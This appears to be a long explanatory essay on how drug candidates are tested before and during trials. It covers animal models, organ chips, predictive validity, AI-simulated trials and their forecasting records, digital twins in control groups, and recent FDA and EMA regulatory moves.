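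Researchers had tested fialuridine in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Xu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2014) lists the doses at which the animals showed no significant abnormalities, including 25 milligrams per kilogram a day for 30 days in monkeys, a hundred times the highest human dose. After the disaster, other researchers gave rats about 2,000 times the human dose for ten weeks, and the rats tolerated it well. Some evidence suggests that human mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy, have a transport protein for such drugs that mouse mitochondria lack.

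Fialuridine had also passed earlier tests in people. In one trial, 24 patients took it for 28 days with only mild side effects. One of them died four months later, and the Institute of Medicine concluded in hindsight that the drug had killed him. At the time the cause was unclear, partly because he had since had gallbladder surgery. Some patients' liver enzymes had risen, which usually means liver damage, but in hepatitis B it can also mean that the immune system is clearing the virus. The panel's chairman said the researchers had done everything they could to protect the patients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deaths in Drug Test Called Unavoidable* (1995). So a month of treatment in patients with the target disease did not predict the effects of three months.

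### Cells, animals and organ chips

Tests on cell cultures put no patient at risk and are cheap to repeat, but the results often don't hold in people, because cells in a dish have no blood supply, no immune system and no disease that develops over years. They can still catch dangers that animal tests miss. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* reports that fialuridine harmed human liver cells at a concentration of about 5 micromolar, while rat cells withstood more than 100 micromolar. Sims found a similar clue for TGN1412 in laboratory work published in 2003, in which a closely related mouse antibody made human T cells multiply at a concentration equal to a dose of about 0.003 milligrams per kilogram, a thirtieth of what the volunteers got.

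Because animals have whole bodies, testing on them can also show what a drug does to organs nobody expected it to affect. Any harm falls on the animals rather than patients, and researchers can repeat the tests, though not cheaply. According to Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), a typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys at up to $50,000 each, for a total of up to $7.2 million. The main weakness is again that results may not carry over to people, as both disasters showed.

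Scientists can make animals more like people. Xu and colleagues replaced most of the liver cells of mice with human ones and gave the mice fialuridine. At 400 milligrams per kilogram a day, the humanised mice were dangerously ill within three days, while ordinary mice took the same dose for two weeks without harm. Blood tests found liver damage in the humanised mice even at 2.5 milligrams, ten times the highest human dose. Sofosbuvir, a related hepatitis C drug that is safe for the human liver, did not damage the livers of the humanised mice. The results are impressive, but the researchers already knew which organ to make human, and nobody knows that in advance for a new drug.

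An organ chip is a small device in which living human cells grow in channels with fluid flowing past them, much as in an organ. In *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022) tested 870 liver chips made by the company Emulate, where several of them worked, on 27 drugs whose effects on the human liver were already known. The chips flagged 80% of the harmful drugs (the sensitivity) and none of the harmless ones (a specificity of 100%), according to the review *In vitro technology and ADMET research in traditional Chinese medicine*. Correcting for how much of each drug sticks to proteins raised the sensitivity to 87%.

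Those percentages come from few drugs. *A proof-of-concept study poised to remodel the drug development process*, a commentary on the study, describes tests of 18 drugs, 15 of them toxic, on cells from three donors. The chip caught 12 of the 15 toxic drugs, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity of about 52% to 96%. It cleared all three harmless drugs, but a test that wrongly flagged a third of all harmless drugs would still do that about 30% of the time.

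Even a perfect liver chip would predict only liver damage. That would be valuable because, according to the commentary, liver toxicity accounts for 21% of toxicity-related drug withdrawals, more than any other kind of toxicity. But the chip couldn't show whether a drug slows lung scarring or relieves depression.

### Regulators and animal tests

US law no longer requires animal tests. As Murphy explains, the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 replaced that requirement with one for "nonclinical tests", a broader term. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to rely less on animals, and in 2026 it began changing its rules and guidance. OncoDaily's *FDA Launches Operation TrialBlazer to Accelerate and Modernize Clinical Development 2026* (2026) lists a progress report in April and a draft guidance in May that would streamline safety testing before trials for some cancer drugs. Another draft, on choosing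 the first human dose, supports using computer models of a drug's action to find the lowest dose likely to have any effect, the approach Sims applied to TGN1412.

On 22 September 2026 the FDA replaced "animal" with "nonclinical" in five parts of its regulations. The new definition covers tests in cells, computer models and living animals, and lists organ chips as an example. Nexithon Technologies says the standard of evidence did not change. A company may submit chip results, but it still has to convince the agency that they predict what happens in people. Emulate has submitted its final evidence for the FDA to qualify the Liver-Chip, which would mean accepting it for a defined use. The decision was still pending in October.

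The FDA has good reason to accept alternatives to animal tests, which predicted the effects of TGN1412 and fialuridine badly. But replacing an animal test with a chip that predicts human harm no better would save animals and money without making trials safer. The changes also mostly concern safety, so they do little to show whether an AI-designed drug works.

### Tests that use human bodies

In a microdosing study, volunteers take an amount of a drug far too small to have any effect, often with a radioactive label that shows up on a scanner, so that researchers can see where the drug goes and how fast the body clears it. The test is close to harmless, and researchers can repeat it. But they can't learn from a tiny dose what a full dose would do. Fialuridine is an example. Doctors later used it as a tracer to find bacterial infections in patients' muscles and bones, at doses 300,000 times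 below the level they estimated to have no effect, and all the patients tolerated it, according to *Imaging of Musculoskeletal Bacterial Infections by [124I]FIAU-PET/CT*. A microdosing study in 1992 would have found the drug equally harmless.

In a deliberate-infection trial, also called a human challenge trial, volunteers receive a vaccine or a placebo, and researchers then expose all of them to the germ. Because everyone is exposed at a known time and dose, researchers can get an answer within weeks from a hundred people or so, instead of following thousands until enough of them happen to fall ill. The FDA approved the cholera vaccine Vaxchora in 2016 largely on the basis of such a trial. The results carry over fairly well because the volunteers really catch the disease, although healthy young adults may respond differently from infants or the elderly. These trials are not harmless, however,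 since a vaccine that doesn't work leaves its volunteers sick. Researchers therefore use infections that they can cure or that are usually mild, and they could not ethically give volunteers cancer or lung scarring.

Some researchers use the bodies of people who have recently died. Bexorg, where Murphy is chief technology officer, keeps donated human brains supplied with fluid for up to 24 hours after death. Scientists can then measure how much of a drug enters the tissue, whether it binds its target and how the proteins in the cells respond. Murphy calls this the missing test environment for brain drugs and estimates that about 99% of them fail in trials. Testing on donated brains avoids the difference between species and can't hurt the donor. But each brain allows only one short run, which can't show whether a drug improves memory or mood. It also wouldn't reveal harm that takes nine weeks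 to appear, as fialuridine's did. Surgeons have run longer tests in brain-dead people whose hearts are kept going by a ventilator. In 2023 a team at NYU Langone in New York kept a pig kidney working in a brain-dead man for 61 days. Few families can agree to that, so it can't become a routine test for thousands of candidates.

### Why a slightly better test beats many more candidates

None of these substitutes is a safe copy of a patient, but some are much better than others at predicting how a drug will perform in patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, use the term predictive validity for how closely a test's ranking of candidates matches their ranking in patients. They express it as a correlation, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means the test is no better than chance. They wanted to explain why the cost of each new drug, after inflation,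 rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 even though laboratory tools became vastly faster.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose each candidate has a true quality, meaning how well it would do in patients, and a test score, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If the correlation between them is ρ, a candidate with a score of s has an expected quality of ρ × s. A team that scores N candidates and picks the best therefore gets, on average,

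expected quality = ρ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected highest score among N random draws. It is 3.24 for 1,000 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000.

Testing 1,000 candidates at a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62, while testing 10,000 at a correlation of 0.4 gives 0.4 × 3.85 = 1.54. The smaller search does better because the highest score grows very slowly as candidates are added, while the correlation multiplies the whole result. The table shows how many candidates a team with the worse test would need to match 1,000 candidates scored with the better one.

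| Correlation of worse test | Correlation of better test | Candidates needed with worse test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | about 23,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | about 75,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | about 1 million |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | about 13 billion |

The weaker the test, the less it helps to test more candidates. Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern with a more detailed model of how often a chosen candidate really succeeds. In their model, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between test results and patient outcomes could offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested.

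The calculation assumes that quality and scores follow a joint normal distribution, a bell curve in two dimensions. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and mostly got similar results. The calculation also treats candidates as independent draws from the same pool, but a design model's proposals often resemble one another, so 10,000 of them may be equivalent to only a few hundred independent ones. The correlation between quality and scores must also hold among the highest scores, which is doubtful when a design model optimises molecules for the test itself, because it may find molecules that score well because of the test's flaws. The calculation also assumes that both teams start with equally good candidates. If AI raises the average quality of the pool, that gain is additional and doesn't depend on the test.

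In a 2026 interview, Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says that everybody in the industry already knew that good models (laboratory and animal tests) beat bad ones, but that the surprise is how far a marginally better model beats a marginally worse one. Scannell thinks that training AI on data from poor biological models only increases "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". Scannell says it is best to combine good models with large searches. In the formula, going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 at a correlation of 0.5 raises the expected quality from 1.62 to 1.93.

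### Measuring validity before the trials finish

This advice is hard to follow because a team can only calculate the correlation if it knows how the candidates did in patients, and by then it no longer needs the test to choose among them. Scannell and Bosley concede that nobody can put a large number of candidates through several tests and then try them in people, so any estimate of the correlation is "at best" an educated guess.

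Even with plenty of time, it would be hard to measure how well a test predicts results in patients. Distinguishing a true correlation of 0.5 between test scores and patient results from one of 0.4, with the usual 80% power, takes about 500 drugs that have both. Few diseases have anywhere near that many. The drugs with patient results are also a biased sample, because companies mostly drop low-scoring drugs before testing them in patients. An improvement in the test can therefore be too small to detect even if it would help more than searching ten times as many candidates.

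Scannell and Bosley suggest that, for each disease, researchers assemble a standard collection of drugs that succeeded or failed in people and run every new test on it. The Liver-Chip study, which Scannell co-wrote, did this for liver damage. The method can't prove that a test will work for a new kind of drug, but it can expose a bad test quickly.

Another approach is to combine tests that go wrong for different reasons, which Scannell calls "uncorrelated wrongness". If four tests each have a correlation of 0.4 with the result in patients and their errors are independent, their average score has a correlation of about 0.66. If all four make the same errors, the average stays at 0.4. Errors would probably be more independent across a mix of human cells, pigs and genetic evidence than across four strains of mice. Scannell uses this argument for a brain disease drug that had positive results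 in 12 blinded studies in macaques, pigs, rats and mice. The errors in those studies may be less independent than they look, because all four species could differ from humans in the same way. Scannell also has a stake in the drug as a co-founder of Etheros, the company developing it.

Companies also have little incentive to develop better tests. Cancer researchers told Scannell that if they paid for a better model, competitors would learn the target as soon as the first patient data appeared, and could then make their own drug without paying for the model. Shaywitz suggests that disease foundations, public funders and groups of companies could share the cost. Shaywitz also warns, from experience at the drug company Merck, that it takes a lot of work to validate an early measurement well enough for a company to stop a programme because of it.

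### Where a good stand-in exists: osteoporosis

Osteoporosis, the loss of bone that makes fractures more likely, shows how a good animal test can help drug development. After menopause the ovaries produce much less oestrogen, and bone breaks down faster than the body replaces it. Researchers can cause the same process in a rat by removing its ovaries. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* reports that these rats reliably predict how patients' bones respond to a drug, and that 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of about 57.8% across diseases.

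The rat model is probably not the only reason osteoporosis drugs have done well in Phase 3. Companies can also measure bone density in Phase 2, which helps them drop weak drugs earlier. But unlike most animal models, a rat whose ovaries have been removed shares a main cause of the human disease and not just its symptoms. Nobody knows how to reproduce the causes of Alzheimer's disease or depression in an animal, since they are much less clear.

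Even in osteoporosis, about one in six Phase 3 trials fails, and rat studies can't show how many fractures a drug will prevent or which rare side effects it will have after several years. Companies still need Phase 3 trials to find out, and those trials are so large and expensive that, according to Teslo, only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

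## Whether a simulated trial can replace a real one

A simulated trial tests a drug on virtual patients, so it harms nobody, and modellers can rerun it whenever they improve the model. If its results also held in real patients, it would give drug developers the safe, repeatable test they lack.

A drug company could use simulated trials to decide which real trials to run, to enrol fewer patients in a control group, or to skip a real trial. The evidence needed for each use depends on the harm a wrong simulation could do. A wrong simulation can lead the company to waste money or drop a good drug, and if it replaces a Phase 3 trial, it can also put a useless or dangerous drug on the market.

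### How modellers build a simulated trial

Modellers start with the real trial's entry criteria, such as age, diagnosis and lung capacity, and generate virtual patients who meet them. They can copy the records of real patients or draw new ones from a statistical model. The model has to preserve the links between traits. For example, older patients with lung scarring are also more likely to have heart disease. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026), a Reuters report, describes how the Copenhagen startup BioinvestGPT uses DNA sequencing to simulate bodies that match a trial's criteria.

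Next, the modellers predict how each virtual patient would do without the drug, usually from the records of similar people. Then they add a model of the drug, which often has this form:

effect = E_max × C / (C + EC₅₀)

Here C is the drug's concentration in the body, E_max is the largest effect the drug can have, and EC₅₀ is the concentration that produces half that effect. Researchers can measure C in Phase 1 and roughly estimate EC₅₀ in the laboratory. E_max, in millilitres of lung capacity, is much harder to know before patients have taken the drug, because it depends on how much the target matters in the disease.

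Finally, the computer adds random variation and dropouts, calculates the endpoint for each virtual patient, and applies the statistical test that the real trial would use. It repeats this thousands of times. The forecast is the share of virtual trials that succeed.

The forecast depends heavily on what the modellers assume about the drug's effect. In the earlier example of a lung trial with 84 patients per group, if they assume that the drug saves exactly 100 millilitres a year, 90% of the virtual trials succeed, which is simply the trial's power. If they expect 100 millilitres but are unsure, with a standard deviation of 50, the share falls to about 75%. If they think there is an even chance that the target has nothing to do with the disease, and assume that the drug saves 100 millilitres if the target does matter, it falls to about 46%. Running ten thousand virtual trials instead of one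 shows how much chance could change the result if the model is correct, but not whether its assumptions are right.

### Forecasting which trials will fail

Novartis expected del-desiran, its drug for a rare type of muscular dystrophy, to bring in $5 billion a year at its peak. In September 2026 a late-stage trial missed its goal, and the company lost $30 billion in market value. BioinvestGPT had run a simulated trial in July and predicted no significant benefit. Beasley reports that BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its analyses of several high-profile trials before the results were known, and that five of the first six forecasts were correct.

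BioinvestGPT also predicted that Biogen's antibody litifilimab would fail in two Phase 3 trials in systemic lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks many organs. On 3 December 2026, Biogen announced that both trials missed their main endpoints.

| Drug | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran (muscular dystrophy) | no significant benefit | missed its goal |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | success | success |
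| Wainua (heart disease) | weak benefit | as forecast |
| Ziltivekimab (heart disease) | failure | failure |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | success | success |
| Pelacarsen (heart disease) | success | did not reduce heart attacks or strokes |
| Litifilimab (systemic lupus, two trials) | failure | failure in both |

BioinvestGPT's forecasts are better evidence than most claims in this field because a news agency received them in advance, so they could not be adjusted afterwards. Still, coin flips would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. Including the lupus trials makes the record seven of eight, which coin flips would match or beat about 4% of the time. But the two lupus trials tested the same drug in the same disease, so they were likely to succeed or fail together. Counting them as one makes the record six of seven and raises that chance to about 6%.

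A coin flip is also too weak a baseline, because always predicting failure would have been right about at least four of the seven drugs. Diana Gallagher, who leads clinical development in immunology at Biogen, told Reuters that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so an algorithm that learns from past trials could be prone to predict failure. Gallagher meant this as a criticism, but it also means that failure was the easy guess. A fair test would compare BioinvestGPT with a simple formula that uses only the disease, the phase and the earlier trial results. If the formula is right 60% of the time, showing that a model with a true accuracy of 80% is better would take about 42 forecasts at 80% power.

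A forecast can also be right for the wrong reason. BioinvestGPT's model rated litifilimab "suboptimal" for the patients in the lupus trials. Biogen reported that the results leaned in the drug's favour and that patients on placebo improved more than in the Phase 2 trial. If the larger placebo improvement hid a modest benefit, the model got the outcome right without predicting its cause. In a third Phase 3 trial, litifilimab clearly worked against cutaneous lupus, which affects the skin.

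The wrong forecast was for pelacarsen, a drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. BioinvestGPT's co-founder Bragi Lovetrue said the company "got the mechanism wrong" because its model ignored inherited differences in the particle's size. That may be correct, but Lovetrue offered the explanation after seeing the result, so only new forecasts can show whether the corrected model is better.

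The company has also predicted that zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill, will fail in Phase 2 trials in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, whose results are due before the end of 2026. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, expressed "immense confidence" in the mechanism and doubted that AI could yet make definitive predictions. A correct prediction would be weak evidence for BioinvestGPT's simulations, because Sotyktu, the Bristol Myers Squibb drug that acts on the same site, failed a Phase 2 trial in ulcerative colitis in 2021.

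Forecasters could make their records more informative by publishing probabilities. Meteorologists score probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of success and o is 1 if the trial succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who was 90% confident in each of six forecasts and got five right would score 0.143. With 99% confidence in each, the same record would score 0.163, because the one mistake is penalized more heavily. The forecasts in Beasley's story are verdicts such as "success" or "weak benefit", so readers can't score them this way.

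### Testing models on past trials

Most published studies use trials that have already finished. *Clinical Trial Outcome Prediction using a Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts Approach* (Mota, 2025), a student project, describes a model that converts information about the molecule, the disease and the entry criteria into text and combines several sub-models to predict whether a trial will succeed. The model did better than earlier ones across trial phases on two public datasets, HINT and CTOD.

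The main danger in this kind of study is that information about the results leaks into the model. HINT's developers guard against this by training on older trials and testing on newer ones. But Mota found that text features written by a large language model were important to the predictions. If that language model was trained on recent text, the text may have included the results of the newer trials, and its description of a drug that failed in 2019 could contain hints of the failure. Forecasting trials that have not finished avoids the problem.

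Insilico Medicine, the company behind rentosertib, published dated forecasts of Phase 2 trials. In 2023 it reported that 79% of the forecasts it could check were correct. But if those trials failed at the average rate in Chancellor's data, someone who always predicted failure would have been right 72% of the time.

Many companies have weaker evidence. Synthesize Bio's *GEM-1 Predicts Clinical Trial Response* describes a model that generates the gene activity of virtual tumours. The company simulated 100 trials of 100 patients for each of two types of lung cancer, treated with antibodies that block both PD-L1 and VEGF, two proteins that help tumours survive. It says the predicted response rates were strikingly close to those observed for three drugs. But the company already had those results, and three drugs is a small sample. If half of all patients respond, trials of 100 people will often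 find anything from 40% to 60% by chance, so a fairly inaccurate model can still look accurate. The model also predicts tumour response, which is a surrogate for survival. According to Drug Discovery News' *Can virtual patients predict whether a drug will succeed*, most current modelling is retrospective and helps researchers understand why a drug succeeded or failed.

For new targets, the weakest part of a simulated trial is probably the model of the drug's action. If no drug has blocked a protein before, the model has to predict how cells respond to a change that nobody has observed in patients. Developers are training "virtual cell" models for this, using gene activity measured in very large numbers of cells. Chatomics' *AI in pharma* (2026) describes a 2025 Nature Methods benchmark that tested five of these models on predicting the effects of changing particular genes. Simple linear formulas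 did just as well, including one that predicts the effect of changing two genes at once by adding up the effects of changing each alone.

Chatomics also cites Anshul Kundaje, a Stanford researcher who thinks current virtual cell models mostly look up the closest known case in networks biologists have already built. If so, the models would be most useful for well-studied proteins and would add little for a new target such as rentosertib's.

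### What a forecast is worth to a company

Even a fairly accurate forecast can be a bad reason to cancel a Phase 3 trial. Suppose a company has 100 drugs ready for Phase 3, of which 55 would succeed, as in Chancellor's data, and a model that correctly identifies 80% of the good drugs and 80% of the bad ones. If the company drops every drug the model rejects, it avoids 36 failures and loses 11 drugs that work. At the $34 million per Phase 3 trial implied by Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, cancelling those 47 trials saves about $1.6 billion. At their average cost of $516 million per new drug, including failures, that would pay for only about three new drugs to replace the 11 lost.

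In Phase 2, where only 28% of drugs pass, the same model would avoid about ten failures for each good drug it rejected, compared with about three in Phase 3. Companies could also use forecasts to change a trial rather than cancel it, for example by choosing another dose or different patients.

When a trial is cancelled, no one learns whether the forecast was right. If companies drop every drug that a model rejects, they cannot tell its correct rejections from its mistaken ones, and its developers will have no new failures to learn from. To keep checking its model, a company could still run trials of a few rejected drugs, chosen at random.

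Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the simulation company QuantHealth, might object to this on ethical grounds. He says human trials will always be necessary, but he questions whether it is ethical to put patients in a trial that will most likely fail, and expects the answer to be no within a few years. However, the average Phase 2 trial will most likely fail, and Phase 2 trials are also how drugs that work are found. The objection becomes much stronger if a model with a proven record gives a drug a 2% chance of success rather than 28%.

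### Digital twins in the control group

In a trial, a digital twin is a forecast of how a participant would do without the new drug. Researchers make it from the participant's data before treatment begins. Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues, in *Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins*, describe DT-GPT, a language model that uses patients' health records to predict how their measurements will change. The team tested it on patients with lung cancer or Alzheimer's disease and on patients in intensive care, according to the University of Melbourne's *AI tool creates ‘digital twins’ of patients to predict their future health*. It was only about 1% to 3% more accurate than the best earlier models.

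Digital twins can make a randomised trial smaller without replacing its control group. Every participant gets a twin, including those who take the drug, and the statisticians then fit this equation:

Y = a + δT + bM + error

Y is the participant's actual result, T is 1 for people on the drug and 0 for people on placebo, M is the twin's forecast, and δ is the drug's effect. Some patients decline faster than others for reasons that have nothing to do with the drug. The term bM accounts for the part of that variation that the twin predicted, so less random variation remains to hide the drug's effect. If the correlation between forecasts and results is ρ, the remaining variance is σ²(1 − ρ²), and the sample-size formula becomes

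n per group = 2 (z_α + z_β)² σ² (1 − ρ²) / δ²

In the lung trial, the company can shrink both groups equally, or it can keep 84 patients on the drug and shrink only the placebo group.

| Correlation between twin and result | Patients per group, equal groups | Placebo patients, with 84 on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 84 |
| 0.3 | 77 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 51 |
| 0.7 | 43 | 29 |

The method is safe because patients are still randomly assigned to the drug or the placebo. Suppose the twins predict 50 millilitres more decline a year than really occurs. The error is the same in both groups, so it changes the constant a but not the estimate of δ. Useless twins, with a correlation near 0, would not reduce the number of patients the trial needs, but they would not make a bad drug look good either. If the company instead had no placebo group and compared treated patients directly with their twins,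 the error would make an inert drug appear to save 50 millilitres a year.

The saving is usually smaller than the table suggests, because statisticians already adjust for simple facts such as age and lung capacity at the start of the trial. If those facts have a correlation of 0.45 with the result, the trial needs 67 patients per group, and a twin with a correlation of 0.5 reduces that by only four. A twin should therefore be judged by how much it improves on the simple adjustment, just as a trial forecast should be judged by how much it improves on a simple formula.

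In 2022 the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, accepted a version of this method from the San Francisco company Unlearn for analysing randomised Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials with continuous endpoints, which are measurements on a scale, such as lung capacity. The agency did not agree that forecasts could replace the control group.

### The argument for skipping the trial

The case for replacing trials altogether depends on four premises:

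1. The purpose of a trial is to find out how a drug affects a certain kind of patient.
2. If a model predicts that effect as reliably as a trial would measure it, regulators don't need the trial.
3. A model can become that reliable.
4. Regulators can know that the model is that reliable for a particular drug before anyone runs the trial.

Nothing in principle rules out the third premise, since bodies follow physical laws, and models are improving quickly. Progress may still be slow, because models need data on how patients respond to new kinds of drugs, and those data come from trials. The fourth premise is harder to meet, because even a perfect model would be useless to a regulator who couldn't tell it was perfect.

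The best evidence that a simulated trial can replace a real one would be a long public record of correct forecasts. An ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in a standard trial. To show with 95% confidence that a model does no worse, its developers would have to forecast the trials of 119 ineffective drugs without once predicting success. To match two successful trials, the traditional standard for approval, they would need about 4,800. Four drugs in BioinvestGPT's record failed, excluding Wainua, for which it predicted a weak benefit. It had predicted success for one of the four. That sample is too small to estimate the true error rate, but the record falls far short of what a regulator would need.

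Biosimilars, which are near copies of complex drugs made in living cells, provide the other strong argument. Regulators used to expect companies to test a biosimilar against the original in a large patient trial. In October 2025 the FDA proposed to drop this requirement for many biosimilars, because laboratory instruments can now detect differences that such a trial would miss. So regulators already accept that a trial can be unnecessary if other evidence answers the question.

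However, this precedent relies on earlier trials having shown that the original drug works. The company only has to show that its copy is close enough, using laboratory measurements and a test in people to check that their bodies absorb and clear it in the same way. But nobody has shown that blocking TNIK helps patients, so comparing rentosertib with an existing drug can't settle whether it works.

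A model's record of forecasts is also least informative for drugs with new mechanisms. A model might be right about 200 drugs for well-understood targets and still fail on a new target, because its record includes nothing similar. A working model would be most valuable for these drugs, because patients whom existing drugs don't help gain the most from new mechanisms.

The first premise is also too narrow, because trials reveal harms that nobody was looking for. A simulated trial can show only the harms its builders know about. A simulation of fialuridine based on the animal data would have predicted no liver damage. In a real trial with 1,500 people on the drug, there is a 95% chance that at least one has a side effect that affects 1 in 500, whether or not anyone expected it. Real trials do miss the rarest harms. A side effect that affects 1 in 10,000 would appear in a trial of that size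 only about 14% of the time, so regulators have to keep monitoring drugs after approval in any case.

Sponsors, the companies that pay for trials, also have an incentive to misuse forecasts. A company could change a simulation's assumptions until it predicts success, then submit only the final version as a reason to accept a small or inconclusive trial. Publishing every forecast before the trial starts would make this harder, just as registering a trial's main endpoint in advance makes it harder to report real results selectively.

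### Matching the evidence to what is still unknown

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a scientist who develops biological drugs and advises regulators, argue that the FDA should state which uncertainty each major piece of required evidence is meant to resolve. They want the agency to accept a validated model, a laboratory comparison or a smaller study when one of these can resolve the uncertainty, and to insist on a randomised trial when nothing else can.

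They discuss biosimilars and a hypothetical first drug for a new Alzheimer's mechanism. The table applies the same reasoning to other cases as well.

| Drug | What is still unknown | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A biosimilar | whether the copy behaves like the original | laboratory comparison and a small study of blood levels |
| A new molecule for a proven target, such as zasocitinib in psoriasis | its benefit and side effects | randomised trials, perhaps smaller ones with digital twins |
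| A drug for a new target, such as rentosertib | whether the target matters in patients | a full randomised trial |
| Any newly approved drug | rare harms | monitoring after approval |

As safeguards, Epstein and Niazi want developers to test their models against real patient outcomes, not just against other models, and reviewers to be able to see the training data, assumptions and known failures. They also want monitoring to continue after approval.

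The proposal is sensible, but it works only if regulators can judge how much uncertainty remains. Litifilimab had promising Phase 2 results in systemic lupus, and then both Phase 3 trials failed. A regulator who had treated the Phase 2 result as nearly conclusive would have been badly wrong. When the FDA is unsure how much uncertainty remains, companies will also argue that they should need less evidence. The proposal would therefore be safest if regulators started from the full requirement and made companies justify any reduction.

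### What regulators have decided so far

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on when it would trust AI models used to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first states the question the model will help answer and the model's "context of use", the exact role its output will play. It then rates the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Finally, it plans tests in proportion to that risk, runs them and documents the results.

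One of the guidance's examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction, where a model's output alone determines which participants stay under observation after a dose. That use is high-risk because a mistake could kill someone and there would be no other evidence to reveal it. By the same reasoning, using a simulation in place of a pivotal trial would carry the highest risk.

The draft does not cover drug discovery, so a company doesn't have to show that the model it used to design a drug is credible. That makes sense as long as a trial tests the candidate itself. The draft also doesn't cover AI that only makes a company's internal work more efficient. It sets no numerical standard, such as how many correct forecasts would be enough to replace a patient trial.

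A 2024 EMA paper is stricter about late-stage trials. The agency expects companies to freeze and document any AI model before anyone learns which patients got which treatment, and it does not accept models that keep learning during the trial. Otherwise a company could adjust its model to fit the results.

In April 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a pilot programme for AI in early trials, in a notice titled *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026). The pilot would cover choosing patients and doses, monitoring safety and deciding earlier whether to continue, according to Hall Render's *FDA Issues RFI on AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026). These uses keep real patients in the trial, so the results can show when a forecast was wrong. The FDA also asked how to measure the pilot's success. Possible measures include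 speed, the quality of decisions and participants' safety (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026). Companies and academics asked the FDA to clarify the pilot's goals and set specific metrics, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

In RAPS's *FDA announces efforts to advance real time clinical trials*, Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, discussed a separate pilot in which the agency would follow trials in real time, and asked, "Can we make a decision based on less information?" The question is reasonable because trials collect a lot of data that reviewers never need, but using less information would be risky if it meant fewer patients and no other evidence to make up for them. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain.

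The largest initiative is SURPASS (Simulation-augmented, Real-time Platform Adaptive Seamless Trials). The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a US agency that funds high-risk medical research, launched it on 30 September 2026. According to *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026), teams that include a drug company will take real candidates through experimental kinds of trials over five years. The agency wants trials that have no separate phases, need fewer patients and use more automation, with data analyzed while the trial is running. Teams will probably include companies that predict drug outcomes by computer. The FDA has helped with the planning.

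The programme's manager, Daria Fedyukina, told Owens that there was no reason not to aim to cut the cost of developing a drug tenfold and halve the time it takes. The programme has no results yet. Jensen (2026) reports in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials as Chinese competition* that the US health department is also considering ending the traditional system of phases. If SURPASS's teams record their forecasts before each trial begins, the programme would produce a public record of simulated and real results for the same drugs, which simulation companies lack.

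## Why a trial cannot be rerun when a better model arrives

Unlike a simulated trial, a real one happens only once, because it tests a particular molecule on particular people at a particular time. If a better design model comes out a year later, the company can use it to design a new molecule, but it has to run a new trial with other patients to find out whether that molecule works.

### What a company cannot get back

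Patients change during a trial. In a year-long trial of a drug for lung scarring, the people on placebo lose lung capacity that never returns, some people on the drug may end up with less scarring than they would have had, and a few in both groups may die. The company can't rerun the trial with the survivors because they are no longer in the condition they started in. Crossover trials are a partial exception, since each patient takes one treatment, waits for it to wear off and then takes the other. Researchers use this design for stable conditions such as mild asthma, but it doesn't work for a disease that gets steadily worse or a treatment whose effects last. The company can recruit new patients instead, but in a rare disease the first trial may have enrolled most of the people who qualify.

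The money spent on a trial cannot be recovered either. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, put the cost of a single pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million.

Repeating a trial also uses up patent life. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before the first human trial. They can recover up to five of the years lost to testing and review, but any delay beyond that shortens the time they can sell the drug without competition from cheap copies. A new molecule gets its own patent, but it has to go through laboratory tests and all three trial phases from the start.

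Meanwhile, doctors start using other treatments. When Nimbus was preparing Phase 2 trials of its psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, in 2021, no drug of its kind was on the market. The FDA approved the first one, Sotyktu, in 2022. Patients then needed to know whether zasocitinib was better than Sotyktu, which a placebo trial couldn't show directly. Takeda, which had bought zasocitinib, ran another trial to compare the two. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum. Repeating an old trial exactly may therefore not provide the comparison doctors now need.

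### Seven years from compound to decision

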